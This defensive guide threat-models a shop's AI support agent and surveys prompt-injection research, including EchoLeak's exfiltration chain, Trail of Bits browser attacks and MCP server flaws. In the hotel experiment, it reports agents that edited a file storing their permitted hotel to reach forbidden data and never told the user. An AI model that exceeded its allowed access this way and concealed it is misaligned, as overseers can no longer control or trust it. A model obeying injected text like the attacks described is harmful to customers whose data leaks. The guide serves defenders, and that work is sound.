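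| Customer table, fields that the shop's software fills in | The shop's software | Yes | A search that returns the record | Until the software updates it | Orders and refunds |
| Staff wiki | Staff, and anyone they quote | Staff yes, people they quote no | A wiki search | Until someone edits the page | Internal notes and procedures |
| Agent's saved notes | The agent, and anyone whose text it has read | No | The agent opening its notes in a later run | Until someone deletes the note | Any customer details in the notes |
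| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The shop's developer, and the supplier of any outside tool | Usually | The start of every run | Until the next change | The shop's internal rules |
| Tool results and error messages | The connected systems, and anyone whose text they repeat | Systems yes, repeated text no | Each tool call | Until the run ends, unless the agent saves it | Depends on the tool |

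The customer table gets two rows in the list because its fields have different writers. With only one row, a reviewer would have to mislabel either the order totals as hostile or the delivery notes as safe.

The agent can read all of these without any action by staff. It reads some only after a search, but any email can start a run, and the email's text can affect what the agent searches for. So an attacker who has put something in the delivery notes can send an email that gives the agent a reason to look up that record, without waiting for an employee to open it.

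The team chat isn't in the table because the agent only posts there. The reviewer should check this in the logs, since some chat tools also return recent messages when they confirm a post. If this one does, the chat needs a row.

### Three hard cases

Suppose only the six staff members can edit the wiki, and one of them pastes a customer's complaint into a page on handling late parcels. A writer is anyone whose chosen words can end up in the source, so the customer has now written to the wiki, and the page is an entry point. It may be a worse one than the mailbox, because the agent probably gives procedures more weight than incoming mail. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which suggests that a customer who imitates a procedure could get that extra weight.

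Staff can write about what outsiders tell them without making every page untrusted, because a summary gives an attacker much less control over the text than a quotation does. Someone who writes "customer complained about a late parcel" has discarded the customer's wording, although a false claim could still survive. The reviewer can therefore look for text that staff copied word for word, for example by searching the wiki for email headers and long quotations. If the shop moves those passages to pages the agent can't read, it can remove "anyone they quote" from the row for as long as staff keep to the arrangement.

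The second case is a price list from a supplier the shop has used for years. It comes through a portal with a login, and the shop has good reason to think the supplier is honest. But the supplier has no right to tell the agent to issue refunds or look up customers, and someone else may have broken into the supplier's account. The price list is therefore an entry point with an authenticated writer, and it is also confidential if the prices are under a confidentiality agreement. The shop may decide to accept the risk after the inventory is done, but that decision shouldn't change what the row contains.

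Finally, suppose the shop gets a parcel-tracking tool from an outside MCP server. The shop's developer reads the tool's description, finds nothing wrong and approves it. A month later the supplier changes the description, and the harness loads the new text at the start of the next run. The developer approved only the earlier version, so the inventory has to record who can change the text. Unless the harness refuses new versions until someone has read them, the supplier can change what the agent reads at any time.

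McKerchar recommends treating any change to a tool definition as a high-privilege action that needs a person's approval. A small team can save a copy of every tool description during the review and have the harness compare it with the current one before each run. This catches changes to the description but not to the program behind it, which could start returning hostile results under the same description, so the tool's results need their own row.

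### Hostile text in ordinary sources

The public web is the easiest place to check whether people write hostile text for agents to find, and Google did so in a study published in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Most of the initial matches came from harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it and then reviewed the results by hand.

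In the remaining cases, some site owners had hidden pranks that told an AI model to change its tone. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, add context to summaries or stay away from the site, and one tried to send agents to a page that never finished loading. Google classified two groups as malicious, a small number of attempts to steal data and commands meant to delete files on the user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google found no significant number of advanced attacks.

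Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no totals, so readers can't tell whether the number of pages rose from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. McKerchar describes this as an increase in malicious "attempts", which may suggest that someone observed attacks on agents, but Google counted text in archived pages. The study cannot show whether any agent read that text, obeyed it or did any damage as a result. It also leaves out most social media and sites behind a login, and it may miss injections with unusual wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of pages containing injections in the same week.

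Khodayari and colleagues supply the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. The count is a minimum because the search could miss disguised text and languages other than English. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments and posts.

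Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Well over half tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce junk, and many others tried to protect content or expose bots. Only 13, on 10 hosts, tried to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues consider customer-support agents the main targets of these 13. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

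Their summarising experiment gives some idea of how often such text works. Models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, about 1.6%, and the rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so obeying did no harm beyond a bad summary. An agent with a refund tool might resist such instructions better or worse, and most of the people who wrote these pages were not targeting one.

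The shop's agent doesn't browse the web, and neither study looked at support mailboxes or customer databases, so we have no comparable rate for the sources it reads. The shop's mailbox and 12,000 customer records are small enough for it to check itself. It can use Google's method without the middle stage, searching for common injection phrases and having someone read the matches. Finding an injection would show that somebody has already tried an attack. Even if the search finds none, the next email could contain the first attempt, and the inventory rows stay the same because they record who could write to each source.

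## Finding the trust boundaries

The inventory lists who can write to each source. The reviewer next looks for places where a stranger's text could make the agent do something the stranger isn't allowed to do, such as read another customer's address. Security engineers call these places trust boundaries and looked for them long before AI agents existed.

### What a trust boundary is

A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parties with different rights and where something other than the model should check them. Except for the part about the model, this idea comes from ordinary threat modelling, which means working out how someone could abuse a system. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as one example. A request that crosses a boundary often needs authentication (who is asking?)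 and authorisation (are they allowed to have this?). The receiving side may also have to validate the data or block it.

Engineers disagree about whether a line counts as a boundary when nothing enforces it. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who defines a security boundary as a wall that code and data can't pass unless a security policy authorises it. The same blog's *Threat Model Thursday* also treats the control as what creates the boundary. For a review, it's more useful to draw the line first and then look for the control, because a missing control is a finding. A third post, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, notes that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should apply there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. A reviewer can keep these separate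 by giving each its own column.

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, an article on Microsoft's developer site, lists its four elements as interactors (outside people and systems), processes, data stores and data flows, with trust boundaries added for security work. For the shop:

1. Draw a box for each outside party, including customers, the model provider and the supplier of any outside tool.
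2. Draw a circle for each program, such as the harness, the mail server and the payment system.
3. Add the stores: the mailbox, the customer table, the wiki and the agent's saved notes.
4. Connect them with arrows, and label each arrow with what it carries.
5. Draw a dashed line, usually red, across every arrow whose two ends have different rights.

The model and the harness should be separate on the diagram even though people call the pair "the agent", because only the harness can enforce a rule. The shop's main boundaries might then look like this:

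| Location | Policy | What enforces it now |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email → model | Customers can supply facts but can't give the agent orders | The agent's written instructions |
| Model → customer table | The agent looks up only the customer it is helping | A limit of 50 records a call, with no check on whose they are |
| Model → payment system | Refunds go to the card that paid, and only when the shop owes one | The payment system checks the card, but nothing checks the debt |
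| Model → outgoing email | A customer's details go only to that customer | Nothing |
| One run → saved notes → later runs | A stranger's claim doesn't become a shop rule | Nothing |

The boundary between one customer and another is easy to miss because no arrow in the diagram crosses it. The shop's customers never exchange data with each other, but they all write to the same agent, which uses one token for everybody, so the boundary between them lies inside the agent.

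### Why the least trusted input matters

In ordinary software, a program's level of trust stays fairly stable. The shop trusts its payment code about as far as it trusts the developer who wrote it, whoever's data passes through. Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat conference in 2025, argues that language models don't work this way. Spelled out, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

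1. A component deserves as much trust as the people who can control its behaviour.
2. A model reads text from several parties at once, and those parties have different rights.
3. Any of that text can change what the model does.
4. Designers can't rely on the model to disregard text from parties without authority.
5. Therefore, designers can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives".

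If each piece of text $i$ in the context has trust level $t_i$, the model's level is

$$t_{\text{model}} = \min_i t_i.$$

Brauchler adds that a model inherits this level when it receives the prompt, so the level can change during a run. An agent that has read only staff notes drops to the level of a stranger when it opens a record containing a stranger's delivery notes. The low level carries to whatever the model writes. If the shop's agent saves a note while handling a stranger's email, later runs should trust the note no more than the email. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?* applies the same rule to messages between agents, so each agent deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input.

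Brauchler concludes that a model exposed to untrusted data should neither read from nor write to sensitive resources. Taken literally, this would rule out the shop's support agent, which has to read both strangers' emails and customer records. His 2024 paper gives a more workable version, which limits the model to what the end user could access. The agent could then look up only the sender's own orders. The shop would need a reliable way to identify the sender, since a "From" address is easy to forge.

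The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because all but one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested resisted at least 98% of ordinary attacks. An agent that resists that many attacks doesn't behave as though strangers controlled it, so "exactly" is too strong a word for how it behaves.

But a stranger can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent and each works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 2%, 35 emails give a slightly better than even chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each reply, or may keep repeating an approach that the model always rejects. The payment system will block a refund to the wrong card on the 35th request just as it did on the first.

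For this reason, Brauchler says guardrails (filters and training that discourage bad behaviour) are statistical measures that should serve as a backup to firmer controls. He also claims that every guardrail will eventually fail, but his examples of compromised systems can't establish that.

Controls written in code fail too, but a developer who finds a bug in the payment rule can fix it, repeat the test and expect the same result every time. Nobody can do that with a model that has a 2% chance of obeying a malicious instruction. The reviewer therefore shouldn't count the model's resistance as the control at a boundary, although it does affect how often an attack will succeed.

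### Boundaries in prompts and in code

Alpay and Alpay designed AgentSecBench (May 2026) to measure the difference between describing a boundary in a prompt and enforcing it. Their benchmark has three tests:

- The model summarises a document whose footer tells it to output a marker word.
- The model answers a question about one tenant, a client whose data the system should keep separate, while another tenant's secret is also in the context.
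- The model has one permitted tool, and a tool result tells it to use a forbidden one.

Each test had eight attack cases, and each case had a harmless twin. With two models and six defence conditions, this came to 576 runs, half of them attacks. An attack counted as successful if the exact marker, secret or forbidden action appeared in the output. Alpay and Alpay also recorded whether the defence had removed the hostile item before the model received the text.

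| Defence | What it does | Attacks that worked | Hostile items removed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes everything on | 37.5% | 0% |
| Delimiters | Marks untrusted text and labels it as data | 43.8% | 0% |
| Document access filter | Removes other tenants' secrets | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tool allowlist | Removes the names of forbidden tools | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| Pattern filter | Replaces suspicious lines | 4.2% | 54.2% |
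| Combined | Applies all of the above that fit the test | 0% | 100% |

These results don't show that delimiters make agents less safe. Of the 48 attacks against each defence, only three more succeeded with delimiters than with no defence. The effect also varied by test. With delimiters, leaked secrets rose from 3 to 9 out of 16, while forbidden actions fell from 15 to 11.

The zero in the last row is also weaker evidence for the combined defence than it looks, because that defence deletes the strings the scoring checks for, and secrets in real systems aren't labelled so clearly. The models only proposed actions and didn't carry them out, so the rates don't apply to the shop.

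Alpay and Alpay's formula is more useful to a reviewer. It gives an upper limit on the risk that a forbidden action is carried out:

$$R_{\text{exec}} \le r\,\big(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,\delta\big).$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the hostile text reaches the model, and $p_{\text{open}}$ is the chance that the model then proposes the forbidden action. If the text doesn't reach the model, $\delta$ is the highest chance that the model proposes the action anyway. The highest chance that a check after the model misses the bad proposal is $r$.

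A support agent has to read its customers' emails, so for the shop $q$ is close to 1 and the limit is roughly $r\,p_{\text{open}}$. The owner can reduce $p_{\text{open}}$ by choosing a better model but can't be sure of reaching zero. For refunds to the wrong card, $r$ is zero if the payment system's rule works. For customer details sent to a stranger, $r$ is 1 because nothing checks the outgoing email, so the limit is roughly $p_{\text{open}}$, which depends on the model.

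### Replacing the model with an attacker

Brauchler calls his first method for finding such gaps "models as threat actors". The reviewer replaces the model in the diagram with an attacker who has the same tools and credentials, then asks what the attacker could do. In the 2025 talk, he suggests a more precise version, in which the reviewer makes the swap only when the model receives untrusted data. In the shop, that happens on every run, because each run starts with an email.

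An attacker in that position could search the customer table, email the results anywhere, give refunds the shop doesn't owe, post in the team chat under the agent's name and save false rules for later. They couldn't send a refund to a card that hadn't paid, or change the wiki or the customer table, which the agent has no tool to edit. Working out what an attacker can and can't do this way takes an afternoon rather than a week of testing.

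Brauchler also advises designers to treat any internal interface that a model can call as if it were open to the public. If the shop's owner wouldn't put the customer search on the shop's home page without a login, the search needs its own check.

A model can still be given an important job, as Brauchler's example of a factory shows. A model decides when conditions have become dangerous enough to stop production, and if it fails, people could die. He would keep the model but add ordinary code that checks for known dangerous conditions and stops the machines even if the model doesn't.

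Putting an attacker in the model's place shows what is possible, but not who could do it. A real attacker doesn't start with access to every tool and first has to write to a source the agent reads.

### The source and sink matrix

A sink is any place where the model's output has an effect. Brauchler puts sources and sinks in a grid to find attackers who can write to a source that leads to a sink they want to reach. For three of the shop's sources and four of its sinks, the grid could look like this:

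| Source, and who can write to it | Email reply | Refund | Team chat | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: anyone | Other customers' details go to a stranger | The shop refunds a purchase it didn't have to | Staff get a false message from their own agent | A false rule affects later runs |
| Wiki: staff, and anyone they quote | Many customers get the same false answer | The agent applies a false refund policy to everyone | The agent repeats a false claim to staff | A false procedure survives a correction to the page |
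| Customer table: anyone who places an order | One customer's delivery notes affect a reply to another | A search during someone else's run sets off a refund | A false message appears with no suspicious email behind it | Text from an old order becomes a rule |

For each cell, the reviewer then asks what outside the model would stop the outcome. In the shop, only the refund column has any protection, and the card check covers only part of the problem. The other nine cells are open. It makes sense to start with the email-to-reply cell, since anyone can write to the mailbox and a reply leaves the company.

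Some cells in a grid like this may be harmless. Brauchler's example marks several as not applicable, apparently because users could affect only their own sessions. For example, a customer who gets the shop's agent to write them an off-topic poem hasn't crossed a trust boundary.

A grid of pairs doesn't show what the agent can fetch in between, so the reviewer has to check that too. For example, the pair "email, reply" leaves out the customer table, but a stranger's email can leak other customers' details through a reply only because the agent can fetch them from that table.

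### Four kinds of crossing

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) offers names for these intermediate steps. It divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones: the chat with the agent, outside servers such as the model provider's, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. Data can cross between the zones in four unwanted ways, each of which has an equivalent in the shop:

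- **INJECTION** brings untrusted text into the chat. In the shop, this is a stranger's email entering the context.
- **CTX_IN** brings sensitive data into the chat, as a search of the customer table does.
- **REV_CTX_IN** uses data from the chat to change something in the user's accounts or history. The shop's closest equivalents are refunds and saved notes.
- **CTX_OUT** uses data from the chat in a request to the outside, such as an email to any address.

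The combinations matter most. With INJECTION alone, the testers got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT let them leak the chat, and adding CTX_IN as well let them take data from other sites where the user was logged in. With INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, they silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter private information.

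Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on several browsers but did not name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It also reported no success rates, so its findings show which combinations are possible but not how often they succeed.

CTX_OUT often includes more than the tools designed to send data. In one attack, the agent requested a made-up subdomain of a permitted website, with the stolen data as part of the name. Looking up that name exposed the data to anyone who could observe the lookup, even if the site never answered. The shop's team chat could leak data in a similar way. Some chat programs fetch a preview of any link in a message, so an internal post could trigger a request to an outside site.

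If another company runs the model, every customer record the agent opens also goes to that company through CTX_IN, even when nobody attacks. The diagram needs a trust boundary there too.

### EchoLeak, one permitted step at a time

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the identifier CVE-2025-32711, is a good test of whether a reviewer has looked at whole paths. In the discoverers' own account, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how his team at Aim Labs got from one email to a leak:

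1. The attacker emails an employee. Mailboxes accept mail from outside, and the attack works from any address.
2. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets the email through. The researchers had phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI.
3. The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email as relevant. The researchers had filled it with sections on common workplace topics so that many questions would match.
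4. The model follows the instructions, picks the most sensitive information in its context and puts it in the web address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it misses this one because of an unusual link format.
6. The browser loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that passes the request on to the attacker's server.

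The employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but does have to ask Copilot something. Willison (2025) says Microsoft received the report in January 2025 and had a fix in place by June. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, records no sign of exploitation in the wild, and Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers.

Schneider uses the case to argue that every component could pass its own review. The mail system accepted mail, the retrieval system found relevant text, the model had permission to read it, and the connectors stayed within their allowlists. He even says the failure wasn't a bug. But Ravia describes a chain of three vulnerabilities, and steps 5 and 6 look like ordinary flaws that a careful component test could have found.

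Still, a better link filter would have blocked only one way for data to leave. The underlying problem is that an outsider's email could determine what Copilot did with internal data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. A reviewer who looks only at the link filter has no reason to ask whether an outsider's email should be able to determine which secrets go into a link.

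The two accounts also describe the email differently. Schneider describes invisible text, while Ravia describes instructions that could pass for a message to the recipient. A team that relied only on Schneider's account might look for hidden text and miss an email like the one the researchers used.

The shop's path from the mailbox through the customer table to outgoing email has the same problem, since every tool works as intended even when a stranger receives 50 customers' details. The reviewer therefore has to follow the data along the whole path. Schneider suggests questions for each point where data crosses a trust boundary, such as whether unchecked tool output can enter memory and whether an attacker can reach any channel that sends data out.

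### Both directions through an MCP server

An outside tool needs two trust boundaries, one for the data sent to it and one for the data it returns. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines both in MCP servers. In a request, text that the requester controls can end up in a dangerous operation, such as a system command. In the tool's result, outside content or internal secrets can come back and influence the model's next step. The study looks for careless handling of data and assumes that the server's developers are honest.

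Hou and colleagues built a program that analyses a server's source code without running it. It finds the code behind each tool, marks data from requesters or outside content, and traces where that data goes. A language model helps with ambiguous cases. The program found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four existing tools found 11.

They then ran it on 15,452 server repositories, which produced 549 groups of suspicious flows. Manual review of these groups confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of these, 111 allowed code execution, 5 affected database queries and 2 let a requester choose which address the server contacted.

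The 87 servers are about 0.6% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of how many MCP servers are unsafe. The reviewers applied strict criteria, and the program doesn't check for login flaws or poisoned tool descriptions and can miss flows in unusually structured code. The results are weak evidence of how often returned text steers a model, because nearly all the confirmed paths end in code execution on the server.

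One of the confirmed servers offers a text editor. Its tool for viewing files checks only that the requested path is absolute, meaning that it starts from the top of the file system, and then puts the path into a system command. An absolute path can still contain characters that start another command.

Suppose the shop adds the parcel-tracking tool from the inventory section, and its server has the same flaw. A customer sends a "tracking number" that contains such characters, and the agent copies it into the tool call. The attack could work even if the model ignored every prompt injection, because the shop wants the agent to copy tracking numbers. The tracking server has to check the number before using it, and the harness could also check its format. The shop should also treat the status text that the tool returns as untrusted, because it may contain words from the carrier or sender.

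### Prompts, screening models and the company network

A system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, has a location and a policy but nothing that enforces the policy. A sentence such as "never send customer data to strangers" is what Alpay and Alpay call annotation, so it isn't a trust boundary. The file that holds the prompt does have a trust boundary, since only the shop's developer should be able to edit it. That boundary protects the rule's wording, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows the rule or keep the wording secret. Brauchler warns that attackers may be able to extract passwords or keys from a prompt.

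A second model that screens incoming text is a harder case because it can stop an email before the agent reads it. If the harness always blocks what the screening model rejects, code enforces the decision. But the decision is still statistical, and the screening model also reads the attacker's text. Brauchler argues that the screening model should therefore be trusted as little as the text it reads, and that safe and dangerous inputs overlap in any case. The EchoLeak email, for example, passed Microsoft's classifier by looking like ordinary correspondence.

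A screen that catches most hostile emails still helps, because it forces the attacker to make more attempts and gives the shop a chance to notice them. However, the reviewer should leave the email row open in the matrix.

The company network is a trust boundary, and it was the first example in Microsoft's list. A firewall can stop a stranger from connecting to the customer database, but it lets email through, and an agent inside the network can act on that email using its own connection to the database. Copilot was open only to employees, yet Ravia's team reached it by sending an employee a message. A reviewer shouldn't mark a tool as safe just because it is "internal".

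Network rules can be more useful for outbound traffic. Shostack + Friends Blog gives the example of Codecov, where an uploader script could read secrets in a software pipeline and connect to arbitrary hosts. Blocking those connections would have been fairly simple. In the shop, the same measure could stop the agent's server from contacting an attacker's website, but it wouldn't stop a leak by email, because the agent has to reach the mail provider to answer customers. The check for email leaks belongs in the email tool, where code can compare the recipient with the customer whose details are in the message.

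## What the agent is permitted to do, and with whose credentials

Brauchler suggests putting an attacker in the model's place, which only works if the reviewer knows what that attacker could do. The agent's permissions are whatever requests the database, mail server and payment system will accept from it. These may go well beyond its job, which the shop's owner would probably describe as looking up orders, answering customers and giving small refunds.

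### Four meanings of "permitted"

People use "permitted" for at least four things, and these can differ even for a single email about a late parcel:

- The task needs one customer's order and the wiki page on late parcels.
- The user, here the customer who wrote in, is entitled to see their own orders and nobody else's.
- The search tool exposes up to 50 records a call, whoever they belong to.
- The credential allows everything the database accepts from the agent's token. Suppose the developer copied the web store's rights when creating the token, so it can also edit and delete records.

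An action normally goes through only if a tool offers it and the credential allows it. If $T$ is the set of actions the tools offer, $C$ the set the credential allows and $N$ the set the task needs, the agent's excess rights are

$$(T \cap C) \setminus N.$$

What the user is entitled to doesn't appear in this formula because nothing in the shop checks it.

The right to delete records isn't part of the excess yet, since no tool offers it, but it is still worth removing. If the developer later adds a tool for correcting addresses, a mistake in that tool could expose the whole table to changes, even with the token's permissions unchanged.

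*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists excessive permissions separately from failed isolation between tenants. The shop has both problems, so taking away the agent's right to delete records wouldn't stop one customer's email from making it fetch another customer's address.

### Needed and granted rights

SRLabs compares the access an assistant needs with the access its token grants, using the example of a helpdesk assistant. The assistant needs to read the ticket a user has opened and search the public help articles. Its token also lets it read every ticket in the organisation, read the internal wiki and call the system that manages user accounts, and the token works outside the application. The assistant never uses these four extra rights, but an injection can exploit them. SRLabs says the example is illustrative and reflects its general findings,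 not one client. In its experience, an assistant usually inherits its identity from a service account that somebody set up in a hurry.

The shop's version needs extra columns, because the customer, the tool and the token may all give different answers:

| Action | Task needs it | Customer is entitled to it | Tool offers it | Token allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the orders of the customer who wrote in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
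| Read other customers' records | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit or delete any customer's record | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read the wiki page on late parcels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the rest of the wiki | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email the customer who wrote in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email anyone else | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refund a purchase when the shop owes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
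| Refund a purchase when the shop owes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The owner should fill in the "needs" column before checking what the token allows, because people can easily think of a use for a right that already exists. To fill in the last column, the reviewer can send each request directly to the staging systems with the test token, without going through the model.

The agent needs the staff-only page on late parcels to do its job, so the shop can't quite follow Brauchler's more workable rule, which limits a model to what the end user could access. A customer may be able to get the agent to repeat that page, so the shop should let the agent read only wiki pages that the shop could tolerate customers seeing.

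Narrowing the credential won't solve the problem in the refund rows, because the token can't encode whether the shop owes a refund. That depends on what happened to the parcel, so the shop needs a check in the payment code or a person to review the case.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

The shop's agent uses one service account for every customer, so every run can access every customer's records. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, an assessment of 100 agents, associate this arrangement with voice agents and with agents that run a business process, such as support. Its one clear advantage is that the logs record the agent's actions under the agent's name. Neelou and colleagues also warn that these accounts pile up in automated workflows, because each new connection adds a long-lived credential and nobody removes it when the workflow ends.

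An agent can instead use the rights of the user it works for, as coding assistants, browser agents and office copilots usually do. A hijacked agent then can't reach anything that user couldn't. This limits the damage a lot if the user is a customer with one order, but hardly at all if the user is the owner. Using the user's rights also makes the logs harder to interpret, because actions an attacker caused appear under the user's name. The shop can't easily do this for its mailbox, because a customer who sends an email hasn't logged in, so the agent has no user rights to use.

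The narrowest option is a short-lived credential that software issues for a single task. Neelou and colleagues recommend funding this, along with inspection of outgoing traffic, before almost anything else. For example, when customer 4812 writes in, the harness could request a token that opens only that customer's orders and lasts ten minutes.

Limiting the token to one customer provides most of the protection against an attack by email. A ten-minute token for the whole customer table would barely hinder it, because the attack takes place during the run, while the token is still valid. Expiry helps when somebody steals a token and tries to use it the next day.

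This only works if something other than the model decides which customer the task concerns. The "From" address isn't enough to identify the customer, so the harness might send a code to the address on file, or accept order enquiries only through a form that requires logging in to the shop.

### When the model supplies the customer number

Many lookup tools take a customer or tenant number as an argument, and the server checks that the caller may access it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains why this design is unsafe when the caller is a language model. Let $E(p)$ be the set of tenants that caller $p$ may access. The server returns the records of tenant $t$ if $t$ is in $E(p)$, and otherwise refuses.

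With an ordinary program, the code determines $t$, so an attacker would have to change the code or steal the credential. When a model fills in $t$, the value depends on everything in the context window, including a stranger's email. The server's check still works exactly as its developer intended, but it rejects only numbers outside $E(p)$. One successful injection can therefore reach

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t),$$

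which means everything the caller may access. For the shop's token, $E(p)$ contains all 12,000 customers, so the check would never refuse a real customer number. The shop's search tool has the same weakness even though it takes names and email addresses, because the model chooses those too.

Baig and colleagues call such a model a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. It holds more authority than the current request needs, it chooses how to use that authority with no guarantee of choosing correctly, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can estimate how often it chooses wrongly but can't prove that it never will.

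The safe variant removes the argument. Instead of `get_orders(customer_id, limit)`, the tool becomes `get_orders(limit)`, and the steps in the shop would be:

1. The harness identifies the customer and obtains a signed session token containing the customer's number.
2. The model calls `get_orders(limit)`, which has no field for a customer number.
3. The server verifies the signature, takes the number from the token and adds it to the database query.
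4. The database returns that customer's orders.

An injection can still make the model try to get someone else's orders, but this tool gives the model no way to request them. If a user legitimately works with several tenants, Baig and colleagues propose that an earlier tool list the permitted ones and the server check the selection. The model still chooses among those tenants.

The server has to apply the restriction to every table in a query. Baig and colleagues studied a hotel-management system in which hotels shared some guest records. In the worst-affected link between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's record. A query that restricted only the reservations would have returned names and telephone numbers from those hotels.

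#### The hotel experiment

To test the design, Baig and colleagues gave agents a hotel task for a user who was entitled to three hotels but was working in one. They compared a tool with a hotel number, a tool without one, and a tool with the number plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. They ran 373 trials across eight model configurations and counted a trial as a leak if a tool returned data from a hotel other than the one the user was working in.

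The main result came from an ordinary-sounding request to compare two hotels, with no injection. Agents using the tool that took a hotel number tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server allowed all 26 reads. The other 15 trials used three versions of GPT-5.6, none of which tried. It is debatable whether the 26 reads were leaks, because the user was allowed to access all three hotels and a real manager might well want the comparison. They do show that the server's check could not distinguish a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one.

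Baig and colleagues tested injections as well. With the same tool, 46 of 132 trials leaked data, and the results varied sharply between models:

| Model | Leaks from a fake system directive in the user's message | Leaks from text hidden in a guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

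Two small open models account for the other four trials and one leak. A shop that switched models to save money could lose most of its protection without changing any code.

The standing instruction prevented leaks in all 33 trials with the comparison request. The trials used only Claude and GPT-5.6, and the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to about 10%.

When the tool had no field for a hotel number, the server never accepted a request for another hotel. But 12 of the 56 agents that received the comparison request still got the data. The agents had a shell, which let them run system commands, and the test setup stored the permitted hotel in an ordinary file. Eleven Gemini agents and one GPT agent edited or replaced that file and called the tool again, and none told the user. The hotel company's real system uses signed tokens, and it rejected altered ones when Baig and colleagues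 tried them. The shop's agent has no shell, but its developer should still keep the harness from storing the customer number anywhere the agent can write, such as its saved notes.

The design restricts an agent only to what its credential allows, which may be far more than the task needs. If the shop switched to `get_orders(limit)` but kept its shared token, the server would still allow access to all 12,000 customers because the token covers them, and the new tool would be as open as the old one. The shop has to change the tool and the credential together.

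### Tools that do more than their descriptions suggest

A tool may also do things that its description doesn't mention, so the "Tool offers it" column can be wrong. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in MCP servers that run on the user's own machine. A person who approves a tool call sees the tool's name and arguments, but the server that carries out the call normally runs with all of that person's file permissions.

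One example is Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. Its tool for adding files to the next saved version didn't check that those files were inside the project. An attacker who could influence the file path could get the agent to add a private key from elsewhere on the machine. When the agent next requested a summary of the changes, the key's contents would appear in the result. Both calls are routine for a coding agent. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

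Huang and colleagues call the problem filesystem capability laundering. A tool $t$ has it when

$$\text{Reach}(t) \not\subseteq B(t),$$

where $\text{Reach}(t)$ is every file access an attacker can bring about through the tool's arguments, and $B(t)$ is the access that the tool's description and setup justify. To confirm a case, they planted a fake credential outside $B(t)$ and ran three tests:

- The hostile call, without a sandbox, had to expose the credential.
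- A normal call, inside a sandbox limited to $B(t)$, had to work.
- The hostile call, inside the same sandbox, had to fail.

They confirmed 150 cases. In 144 of them a plain file path was enough, and in 38 the test got past a check the developer had written. The sandbox stopped all 150 attacks, but this isn't a measured success rate, because a case had to pass the third test to be counted.

In the same study, 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) appeared to have file access although their main purpose was something else. Many programs save files for good reasons, so Huang and colleagues treat these as servers worth checking, not as confirmed violations. They used a language model to help infer the boundaries $B(t)$ and haven't measured how accurate those boundaries are. The tests began with the tool call, so they don't measure how often an injection would get an agent to make that call.

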